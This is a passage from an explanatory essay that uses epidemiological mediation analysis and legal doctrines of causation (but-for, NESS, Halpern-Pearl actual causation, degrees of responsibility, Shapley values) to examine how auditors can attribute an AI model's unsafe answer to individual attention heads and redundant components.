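Babies whose mothers smoke tend to weigh less at birth, and babies with a low birth weight are more likely to die. But among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke are more likely to survive than those whose mothers do not. If birth weight is the mediator, a researcher who compares babies of similar weight might conclude that the direct effect of smoking is protective.

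*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes VanderWeele's explanation. A baby may be small because the mother smokes, or for another reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect. If the mother does not smoke, a small baby must have one of the other causes, which can be much more dangerous. Suppose that 80 of 100 small babies born to smokers are small because of smoking and have a 3% risk of dying, while the other 20 have birth defects and a 20% risk. The average risk for these 100 babies is 6.4%. If all the small babies of non-smokers have birth defects, their risk is 20%. Comparing only small babies therefore makes smoking look protective, even though it helped none of them.

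The problem is that the birth defect, which is unmeasured, affects both the mediator (birth weight) and the outcome (infant death). Measuring everything that affects both smoking and infant death would not solve this, because the defect does not affect smoking. This is one way that adjusting for the mediator, the most common method of estimating direct effects, can give a wrong estimate, as Robins and Greenland had warned in general terms.

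Researchers are still working on versions of the paradox. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* dates its discovery to about six decades ago, when Yerushalmy found lower mortality among preterm babies of smokers than among those of non-smokers. The study concerns preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and endangers the baby. Doctors often deliver these babies early to prevent stillbirth, but early delivery carries its own risk. When researchers treat preterm birth as the mediator, the direct effect of preeclampsia appears protective, and the harm seems to run entirely through early birth. A hospital that took this literally might stop delivering early, which could lead to deaths.

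### What changes when the patient is a network

The birth-weight paradox arises because researchers cannot set a baby's weight and can only compare babies who happen to have the same weight. An auditor can set any activation in a model, so no hidden common cause can distort the result. The auditor can also measure natural effects, as Vig and colleagues did in their gender-bias experiments, without making the assumptions that Robins and Pearl disagree about.

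An auditor has this protection only when intervening on the model. Suppose an auditor instead searches stored conversations for cases where a refusal feature was weak, and compares those that contain a certain jailbreak phrase with those that do not. Where the phrase is absent, something else must have weakened the feature, perhaps a more elaborate trick that also makes harmful answers more likely. The phrase could then appear to make the model safer. Reading activations from logs is observational research, so it is open to the same errors as a study of birth records.

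Researchers can also run a version of an experiment on networks that is hard to carry out in medicine. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that Robins and Richardson showed in 2011 that a trial could in principle measure natural effects if the treatment has two separable parts, one that affects only the mediator and another that affects the outcome without going through the mediator. For the contraceptive pill, this would mean one ingredient that prevents pregnancy and another that promotes clots. Few drugs are likely to divide this way. But in a transformer, the unembedding matrix and each later component read a component's output separately, so path patching can send the altered output to some of them and the original to others.

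Interaction is harder to avoid. It disappears only at the model's output, and only if the auditor holds the final scale factor fixed. The margin is then a plain sum, so a component's direct effect on it doesn't depend on the values of the other components. Controlled and natural direct effects are then equal, as Pearl notes they are in any linear system, and a component's direct and indirect effects add up to its total effect. Earlier in the network, components can interact. In the four-part model, ablating U does nothing to the margin if the auditor holds A at 3, but lowers it by 2 if the auditor holds A at 0.

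The baseline matters just as much. With the dangerous prompt as the baseline, switching to a harmless topic in that model lowered the margin by 2, yet none of the fall seemed to pass through A or any other route. With the harmless prompt as the baseline, each route appears to carry the whole effect. Inserting A's output from the dangerous run raises the margin from 0 to 2, and so does using the dangerous topic while holding A at 0, because B switches on. An audit should therefore state which run served as the baseline, and ideally report both directions.

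With more mediators, the number of possible answers grows quickly. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* considers two mediators, the first of which also affects the second. The exposure can then affect the outcome by four routes, which are directly, through either mediator alone, or through both. The effect along any one route has eight versions, because each of the other three routes can carry the exposed or the unexposed value. In the most obvious version, the other three all carry the unexposed value, but the four effects defined this way need not add up to the total effect. They do add up if the researcher switches the routes to exposed one at a time and records the change at each step, although a different order can give different numbers. A transformer has far more than ten routes, and with only ten, the effect along each would have 512 versions.

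Another choice is the scale on which to measure the outcome. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the measure that Vig and colleagues used with the logarithm of an odds ratio, so that direct and indirect effects would add up to the total. The change shows that some failures to add up come from the scale. Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" each have a 50% probability, and two heads can each add 2 to the log odds of "Sure". Together they add 4, so they don't interact on that scale. But either head alone raises the probability of "Sure" to 88%, a gain of 38 points, while both together raise it only to 98%, a gain of 48. An auditor who measures probabilities could mistake this for one head backing up the other.

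The last difficulty is that an intervention can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Richardson and Rotnitzky stress that a controlled direct effect makes sense only if someone can describe a definite intervention on the mediator. This is easy for an activation, but the resulting state may still be one that the model could never reach by itself, such as A ablated while every later component behaves as if A were intact. This does little harm to a direct effect on the margin, because the auditor only adds up recorded numbers and no component has to process the mixed state. It matters more when some components are free to react, as in activation patching or partial freezing. Those components receive an input that combines two runs, and their response may reveal little about how they behave on real prompts.

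Epidemiologists can avoid artificial combinations by studying only people whose mediator would have been the same with or without the exposure. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that this fails if the exposure changes everyone's mediator, as can easily happen when the mediator is continuous. Activations are continuous, and ablating a component will usually shift the activations of most later components at least slightly. An auditor could use only prompts on which the later components barely change, but on those prompts the direct and total effects already agree.

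## How does the law treat causes that were not strictly needed?

Epidemiologists mostly study groups, but a court has to explain a single event, as an auditor does after one unsafe answer. Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which says that an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a non-binding summary of US injury law that judges often follow, adopts this test in section 26. The act need not be the only cause. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) gives the example of someone who poisons a man already weakened by several diseases. If the man would have lived without the poison, it caused his death, even though the diseases contributed.

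Measuring the total effect of a single ablation makes the same kind of comparison as the but-for test. The court imagines that the act did not happen, lets later events take their course, and compares the result with what did happen. The court's test gives a yes or no, while a total effect is a number. If ablating a head lowers the margin for "Sure" from 5 to 1, the head's total effect is large, but the model still answers "Sure", so the head is not a but-for cause of that answer. In the four-part model, U is a but-for cause of the unsafe answer because the answer loses its lead without U, but A is not, because B takes over when A is ablated.

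Courts also have to decide what to imagine the defendant doing instead. Suppose a speeding driver hits a pedestrian. The collision would not have happened if the driver had stayed at home, but it might still have happened if the driver had kept to the speed limit. The first comparison resembles zero ablation, and the second resembles swapping in an activation from a harmless prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that courts are inconsistent on this, and only occasionally excuse a defendant because the harm would have happened without the wrongful part of the conduct.

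### Two fires

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, and a second fire of unknown origin approached from the northwest. The fires merged 940 feet from the property and destroyed it. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was a but-for cause.

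The court nevertheless held the railway liable for the whole loss. It could find no way to divide the damage between the fires. It also reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could use the other as an excuse, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. The court would make an exception if the second fire had a natural origin, such as lightning, or was so large that it absorbed the first, but the railway would have to prove this. The court declined to apply the rule from its earlier decision in *Cook*, where it had let a railway off because nobody had identified the origin of the other fire.

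The Minnesota Supreme Court had already gone further in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). The plaintiff argued that a locomotive had started a fire in a bog in August 1918, and that it smouldered until October, when it flared up and burned his property. The railway blamed the great fires that were sweeping the region that day. The court held that the railway would still be liable if its fire had merged with one for which nobody was responsible, provided that the railway's fire was "a material element" in the destruction.

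The two courts therefore disagreed about natural fires. Lightning can start a fire as destructive as a locomotive's, so the disagreement is about who should pay for a loss that nature would have caused anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts now almost always hold the defendant liable in such cases. The amount owed is a separate question, and Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, finds that a draft Restatement on remedies takes no position on it when a wrongful cause and an innocent one act together.

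### Tests that count both fires

For much of the twentieth century, lawyers explained these results by saying that each fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss. This test is loosely like a threshold for direct effects, because it depends on how much a cause contributed rather than on what would have happened without it. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law centre at Harvard, describes the phrase as a rhetorical device and says that lawyers came to confuse the two-fires cases with claims about toxic substances, where "substantial factor" serves a different purpose.

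The phrase also sets no threshold. In *Burrage*, the government's lawyers proposed a similar test but could not specify how substantial a cause had to be. The U.S. Supreme Court wondered whether making a death 50% more likely would be enough, or 15%, or 5%. An auditor who blames every component with a "large" direct effect would also have to specify how large the effect must be. Garmisa (2021) reports that the third Restatement dropped the substantial-factor test in 2010, and that the highest court in Massachusetts later returned to but-for cause in most cases.

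The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more precise alternative, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It is called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, states it, an event A caused an outcome if there is a set of events such that

1. every event in the set, including A, actually occurred;
2. the set is sufficient for the outcome;
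3. the set without A is not sufficient.

Each fire in *Kingston* passes the test because it was sufficient without the other. The test also covers causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. The Restatement gives the example of three people who lean on a car at the same time and roll it off a cliff. Each pushes too weakly to move the car alone, but any two would be enough, so no one person was needed. All three are still causes, because any two of them form a sufficient set and both are necessary to that set.

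The test also gives a clear result for the four-part model. Together, A's contribution of 3 and C's of −1 guarantee that the unsafe answer leads, whatever B does, because B never subtracts. C's contribution alone does not guarantee this, so A is a cause. B is not a cause because it contributed nothing on this prompt.

Section 27 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact*, gives a more direct rule. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a cause. In the case of the fires, we imagine that one didn't happen and apply the but-for test to the other.

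An auditor can do the same by ablating one component before testing the next, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does. But a careless auditor would then blame B, which looks like a but-for cause once A is off. Section 27 avoids this mistake because it applies only to acts that occurred. The auditor similarly needs to check whether the component was contributing in the original run.

### Fires and poisoned tea

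The two fires are a case of overdetermination, in which both causes are at work and each is sufficient. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before the other can. Halpern discusses an example from Wright in which Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots her and kills her instantly before the poison takes effect. She would have died even without the shot, so the shot fails the but-for test if the harm is simply her death. The law still holds the person behind the preempting cause (here David) liable for the death, and not the person behind the preempted one (Claire).

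In a network, the fires correspond to parallel redundancy. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the margin for "Sure", the rest of the model subtracts 2, and ablating a head doesn't change what the remaining parts contribute. The margin is 4 with both heads intact, 1 with one ablated, and −2 with both ablated. Preemption corresponds to an idle backup, such as B in the four-part model.

| Component | Direct effect of ablation | Total effect of ablation | Does the answer change? | Legal counterpart |
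|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the two parallel heads | −3 | −3 | No | One of two merging fires (liable) |
| A, with B as its backup | −3 | 0 | No | David's shot (liable) |
| B | 0 | 0 | No | Claire's poison (not liable for the death) |

None of these ablations changes the answer, so a plain but-for test would not count any of the components as a cause. The margin does show that each parallel head matters, because their contributions add up. Only the direct effect reveals A's contribution. In all of these examples, the direct effect matches the law's verdict.

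Measuring direct effects would not expose all redundant components. Suppose that two early heads each signal that the topic is dangerous, and a later head adds 3 to the margin if it receives at least one signal. The early heads write nothing directly to the output, and removing one leaves the other's signal in place. They are as much like the two fires as the parallel heads are, but each has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 0, so only ablating both together would expose them.

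B also differs from the poison because B was inactive until someone ablated A, whereas Claire had acted and the poison was already in Pamela's body. B is more like a second gunman who would have fired only if David had missed.

The NESS test has trouble with the poison case because Claire's act seems to pass it. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it seem sufficient for her death, and drinking the tea without the poison is not. Wright answers that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, since she dies either way, and that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines it formally: a set is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values all the other variables take. An auditor could test this by intervening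 on a model with four parts, but could not try every combination of values in a real network.

Even after a court has identified who caused an injury, later events can affect how much that person owes. Sebok imagines a basketball player with a five-year contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career, and a year later, just before the trial, a doctor's malpractice causes an injury that would have ended it anyway. Under the draft Restatement, the cyclist owes the full $5 million. If a natural event had caused the second injury, the cyclist would owe only $1 million. Sebok cannot see why these cases should differ, since in both the player would have lost the last four years' earnings even without the cyclist.

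### A drug death and a shared loss

In 2014 the Supreme Court decided two cases about contributing causes within three months and reached very different results. In *Burrage*, Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the use of an illegally sold drug. Two medical experts testified that heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it.

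The jury convicted Burrage after the trial judge told them that a contributing cause was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that charge, holding that "results from" ordinarily means but-for cause. The opinion illustrates this with baseball. If a team wins 1–0, its victory results from its only home run, but nobody would say this of an early home run in a 5–2 win. The Court did not decide how to treat a drug that would have been enough to kill by itself, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

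Part of the difficulty was evidence, since nobody could rerun Banka's last day without the heroin. But better evidence would not have settled the legal question. Even if the other drugs would have killed Banka anyway, the heroin still contributed to the way he died, and the Court had to decide whether that was enough for the longer sentence. It held that it was not.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned a woman whose uncle had sexually abused her as a child and made images of the abuse. Thousands of people obtained the images. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing illegal images, including two of her. The woman sought nearly $3.4 million from him for lost income and treatment, under a law that required offenders to compensate their victims.

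The victim would probably have suffered the same losses without Paroline, who was one of thousands of people who possessed her images and whose name she did not know. His conduct alone was also not enough to cause those losses. One lower court had therefore awarded her nothing from him, while another had made him liable for the losses from the entire trade in her images. The Supreme Court rejected both results. It declined to give a formula, but told the trial court to set an amount that reflected Paroline's relative role, based on factors such as the number of other offenders, how many images he had, and whether he had distributed any.

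The Court acknowledged that such causal tests are "a kind of legal fiction", because conduct that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome cannot strictly be said to have caused it. It accepted a limited version of the fiction because otherwise every possessor could avoid liability by pointing to all the others, and a victim of thousands of people would receive less compensation than a victim of one.

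A network can have the same structure. Suppose that 1,000 features each add 0.004 to the margin for an unsafe answer and the rest of the model subtracts 2. The margin is then 2, and ablating any one feature lowers it only to 1.996, so no feature is a but-for cause of the answer. Together the features account for the answer, but an auditor who looked for a single culpable feature would find none.

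The purpose of a rule can influence which test of causation a court uses, but only within limits that the legislature sets. A 20-year sentence for a death is hard to justify unless the death depended on the crime, but in *Burrage* the Court insisted that policy was beside the point and that it was applying the words of the statute. A compensation scheme fails if a large group of contributors can escape liability one by one, but in *Paroline* the Court turned to purpose only after deciding that the words left room for another test. An auditor has no statute to interpret, and so has more reason to start from what the finding is for.

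### Discrimination with everything else held fixed

Discrimination law shows that "but for" can describe a direct effect as well as a total one. In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited its earlier rulings that laws forbidding employers to act "because of" a worker's age or a complaint about discrimination require but-for cause. But to apply this test to a trait such as race or sex, a court must decide whether the person's qualifications should change along with the trait.

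In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. Pearl quotes this as an example of a natural direct effect, with the employee's qualifications among the mediators.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a company that hires only people with previous experience. Sixty of the men and 30 of the women have it. The company hires half of the experienced men and 40% of the experienced women, which makes 30 men and 12 women. If it hired experienced women at the same rate as experienced men, it would hire 15 women. Bias in the decision therefore accounts for 3 of the 18 hires separating men and women, and the experience requirement accounts for the other 15.

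In law, disparate treatment means that an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait. This resembles the direct effect, which here is 3 hires. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. It is closer to the total effect, which also includes the route through experience. The match is rough. A plaintiff usually has to identify a particular practice, and an employer can defend a practice that the job requires, so the company would not automatically be liable for all 18 missing hires.

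A disparate treatment claim combines the but-for test with holding everything else fixed, whereas a court in an injury case lets later events change in response. An auditor who reports that an answer would not have occurred "but for" a certain attention head should therefore state whether the other components were held fixed or allowed to change. Congress removed the but-for requirement from some discrimination claims in 1991, so it can be enough for a trait to have been one motivating factor in a decision.

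### The limits of the analogy

Much of this law is about fairness between people. The railway in *Kingston* had to pay partly because otherwise an innocent owner would have borne the loss. An auditor comparing two attention heads does not need to compensate anyone or stop defendants from escaping liability by blaming each other. The auditor also has no reason to copy the law's distinction between natural and human causes, because a backup that can sustain an unsafe answer matters equally whether it arose by accident or someone trained the model to have it.

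Beckers sets out three conditions for holding an agent responsible for an outcome. The agent must have had control over the action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. As with ordinary blame, only the causal condition can apply to an attention head.

Even the causal part of a legal verdict may include a judgement about responsibility. Courts require but-for cause or one of its substitutes, and also "proximate cause", a close enough connection between the act and the harm. In *Paroline*, the U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of a victim who has a car accident on the way to therapy. The accident would not have happened without the crime, but it would be strange to make the offender pay for it. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes a long dispute over whether such verdicts are findings about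 causation or disguised judgements about who should pay. An auditor leaves out remote causes because changing them would be no use, and so can avoid this dispute.

The difference is clearest when something fails to act. People are usually liable for failing to prevent a harm only if they had a duty to prevent it. Even when two people had such a duty, courts mostly hold neither liable if either failure alone would have been enough for the harm to occur, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request only when two safety features are both active, and both were inactive. Activating just one would not have prevented the unsafe answer, so neither failure is a but-for cause. A court might therefore excuse both, but a developer who wants the model to refuse has to repair both.

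## How can responsibility be divided among parts that back each other up?

An auditor has to search hundreds of heads or millions of features for the components that might be responsible, whereas courts usually know who the suspects are before they ask which of them caused the harm. The usual search method is to ablate one component at a time. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that this method fails in two predictable ways, both because it relies on the same idea as the courts' but-for test.

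### Two rocks and a boulder

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. An investigator who removes one throw at a time will conclude that neither broke the bottle. Such coincidences are rare in daily life, but a layer of a network contains thousands of neurons that act at once, some with similar effects. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, which both activate a later neuron that predicts the names of countries. If either alone can bring the later neuron close to its maximum, ablating one hardly changes the later neuron's activation.

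If Suzy's rock arrives first, this is a case of preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. He expects ablation to find the first cause in such cases and miss only the backup. But ablation also misses the first cause when the rest of the model makes up the whole loss. For example, ablating one part at a time misses both A and B in the four-part model, where U switches on A, B takes over if A is off, and C subtracts a third of A's output.

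The other problem is that an outcome can depend on a step without depending on what led to that step. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, in the four-part model, ablating A changes C's output and ablating C changes the margin, but ablating A leaves the margin at 2.

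An auditor who keeps only the components whose ablation changes the answer can lose part of the explanation. Earlier research on a small model, Pythia-70M, had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller traced what drove the feature's activation, rather than what drove the model's output, he found earlier features that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Tracing every local link would make the graph too large to read, so he recommends keeping only some.

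Mueller considers two objections. The first is that it is acceptable for a search to miss a few causes. He replies that the misses may not be random, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds. The second is that effects in networks are a matter of degree, so even a partial cause should change the margin a little. He replies that effects can still cancel along a chain, and that researchers usually convert their measurements back to yes or no with a cut-off.

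The objection about degrees is stronger than this answer suggests. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several causes produce one effect, their contributions usually add up. When they do, an auditor could measure each cause's contribution.

### Evidence since 2024

Later work partly supports that expectation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models that take both images and text respond when an image conflicts with what the model has learned to expect. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads that promote the expected answer changed the answer in some examples. In 85.5% of those examples, no single-head ablation changed it. The figure was only 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even when the answer stayed the same, single ablations lowered the margin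 by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Only the answer was overdetermined, so an auditor who measured margins would have found these heads.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of a stronger kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues classified the connections feeding into each component by analogy with logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums them. Removing one input changes the output of an AND gate but not an OR gate, while inserting one input into a run on a reference prompt changes the output of an OR gate but not an AND gate. They therefore labelled a connection OR if it mattered on insertion but not on removal. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and the connections into the same OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same function,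 as one would expect of interchangeable parts.

The OR label does not separate overdetermination from preemption. Part A would count as an OR input because inserting it has an effect but removing it does not, even though its partner, B, is idle. The labels also depend on cut-offs, and Chen and colleagues warn that an ADDER can be mislabelled as an OR gate if the insertion search keeps more connections than the removal search.

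*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) found at least two redundant carriers of the same information in each of five separately trained small networks, and some joint ablations made the behaviour collapse. Trained networks can therefore contain real redundancy, but it is still unknown how often this underlies an unsafe answer in a large model.

### Actual causes

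"Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about one event. Philosophers call the second kind actual causation, and it is what an auditor wants to establish about a single unsafe answer. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that handles many of the cases where simple removal fails. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if

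1. X had the values x, and φ occurred;
2. there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values w;
3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where M is the model and u the prompt. Versions that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 also allowed W to take values that it did not actually have. The 2015 version only allows variables to be frozen. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Freeze that fact, take away Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Nothing that the investigator can freeze makes the bottle's fate depend on Billy's throw.

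For a single component, direct and total effects are the two extremes of this test. If W is empty, all later components can react, and the test is whether the total effect is large enough to change the answer. If W contains every other component, the test is whether the direct effect is large enough to do so. Halpern's definition also allows every choice of W in between.

Suppose the outcome in the four-part model is that the margin is above zero. U is a cause because removing it alone drops the margin to 0. A is also a cause, because ablating it while holding B at its actual value of 0 brings the margin to 0. B is not a cause, because its output was already 0 and the only other value it can take would raise the margin. C is not a cause either, because it was lowering the margin.

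The definition treats simultaneous causes differently. In the comparison with merging fires, a later head adds 3 to the margin if it receives a signal from at least one of two early heads. Removing one early head does not change that contribution, even with other components frozen, because the other early head still sends its signal. Only the pair is a cause, and each early head is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

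That verdict depends on how finely the auditor divides the network. Suppose the later head consisted of three units, one that responds only when both signals are present and two that each respond to a different signal when the other is absent. An auditor could then freeze the two idle units at zero and remove one early head, and the margin would fall to 0. Each early head would now be a full cause, although the network's behaviour is the same. In his earlier account of the theory, Halpern sees this dependence on the causal model as a strength, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. This helps an auditor less, because there may be no agreed way to choose between heads, neurons and features.

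Freezing can also create causes that seem spurious. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. With the poison frozen in place, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

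The same can happen in a network. Suppose one component adds 3 to the margin, a second, later component subtracts whatever the first added, and the rest of the model contributes 1. The margin is 1 with or without the first component. But if the auditor freezes the second at −3 and ablates the first, the margin drops to −2, so the first counts as a cause. A direct effect has the same weakness. Halpern would deal with such cases by excluding abnormal combinations of events, but it is unclear what would make a combination of activations abnormal.

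Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) worry that researchers tend to propose a definition of causation that fits the known examples and revise it when someone finds a counterexample. They see little reason to trust such a definition on new cases, and they say that none so far has satisfied everyone. Most of the examples also use variables with two values, whereas a model's activations are continuous. The account in *What caused what?* considers every alternative state of the system at once instead of looking for a single revealing one.

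### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number to it. If k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on a given cause, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1).

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Anyone who is not a cause of the result has a degree of 0.

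In the four-part model, U and A both score 1, while B and C score 0. A scores 1 because holding B at its actual value doesn't count as a change. That is debatable, since B would have switched on without A. The same problem arises in Chockler and Halpern's rock-throwing example. Suzy's score is 1 if the investigator may suppose that Billy throws and somehow misses, but 1/2 if the investigator must suppose that he never throws. Likewise, an auditor who counts disabling B as a change will score A at 1/2.

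The reciprocal of a component's score is the size of the smallest group, including that component, that must change together to change the answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 features that each add a little to the margin, bringing the margin from 2 to 0 would require ablating 500 of them, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/500. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check that a system can survive failures, since a low score for every component means that no single failure is fatal. When the answer is unsafe, low scores are a problem because no single ablation will prevent it.

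These scores are not shares of responsibility, because they don't have to sum to 1. The 1,000 features' scores sum to 2, and the eleven voters' scores sum to 11/6. The size of a contribution matters only if it affects the count, and the score can change if the auditor splits a head into neurons.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent believed before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10, his expected responsibility given what he knew. A head has no beliefs, so this kind of blame does not apply to it.

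### Sharing out the margin

An auditor who wants shares that add up can use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint project. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the margin when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders:

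φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of components, the sum covers every set S that leaves out component i, and v(S) is the margin when only the components in S are intact. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied this to attention heads by switching off every head outside the set. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) explains the appeal of the method. It is the only rule that meets four conditions of fairness, one of which is that a component that never adds anything to any set gets zero.

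The model's four parts have 24 possible orders. B makes a difference only in the 4 orders where it comes after U and before A. It adds 2 each time, so its value is 4 × 2/24 = 1/3. C subtracts 1 whenever U and A both come before it, which happens in a third of the orders. U has the highest value because neither A nor B has any effect without it.

| Part | Fall in the margin if ablated alone | Actual cause of the unsafe answer? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
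|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| A | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | No | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | −1 | No | 0 | −0.33 |

The Shapley values add up to 2, the whole margin. They also reveal redundancy that doesn't show up in direct or total effects. In the example with two early heads, the later head gets 2 of the 3 points and each early head gets half a point, although ablating either early head alone has no effect.

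The drawback is that these values no longer describe the run that produced the answer. B gets a third of a point for what it would have done in damaged versions of the model, and you can't tell from that number whether B was active in the run or an idle backup. A wrote 3 points to the margin but gets only half a point, partly because B could have replaced it. The values are therefore unsuitable for explaining how the unsafe answer came about on this prompt. They are more informative about which parts can produce it.

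The model is also severely damaged in many of these comparisons, and may behave strangely as a result. In a random order, half the other components are missing on average when a component's turn comes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the task of naming who receives a drink. Ablating the 26 heads in the known circuit of GPT-2 small lowered the margin by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Restoring the other 118 heads to the fully ablated model would therefore make it worse at the task, and Shapley values would include that effect in their average.

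Calculating exact Shapley values requires every possible set of parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) calculates them for the three inputs of a single head, which takes 2³ = 8 combinations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) worked with ten heads of GPT-2 small, which form 1,024 sets, and needed about 21 minutes on one processor. All 144 heads would form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. The most redundant pair of the ten heads had different known roles, so an auditor could not have found it by grouping heads with the same role.

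Shortcuts rely on assumptions that can fail when parts back each other up. *MinShap* (2026) assumes that if restoring a component has no effect on a partly ablated model, it will still have none after other parts are restored. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail when parts are strongly redundant or when the model reorganises itself after an ablation. The assumption fails for A, which has no effect until U is restored.

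### Searching for groups

Auditors can also search for redundant groups directly. The table shows how many altered runs per prompt some simple searches require on a model with 144 heads.

| Search | Runs | Finds A? | Finds B? | Finds the two early heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one at a time | 144 | No | No | No |
| Ablate every pair | 10,296 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insert one at a time | 144 | Yes | No | Yes |
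| Ablate A, then test the rest again | About 290 | Already known | Yes | No |

Joint ablation is the most thorough method, but the number of runs it needs rises steeply with the size of the group. Testing every group of three would take 487,344 runs and would still miss a behaviour with four independent supports. A successful joint ablation also doesn't show which members of the group were active in the original run.

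Mueller recommends testing both removal and insertion, which takes only about twice as much compute as ordinary ablation. Chen and colleagues found that removing circuits identified with both tests harmed GPT-2 small's performance more than removing circuits of the same size identified by removal alone. Repeated searches with both tests also found more similar circuits.

The two tests can rank components very differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

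removal effect = insertion effect + interaction,

where the interaction measures how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. For A this is 0 = 2 + (−2). In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the paired prompts differ in a single word. On the drink task, with three unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Closely matched prompts make the tests agree, because they leave less room for interaction.

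Insertion can also miss parts that matter. In the drink task, some early heads matter only if other heads are active at the same time, so inserting their outputs one by one has almost no effect. Neither test finds B, whose output is 0 on both prompts.

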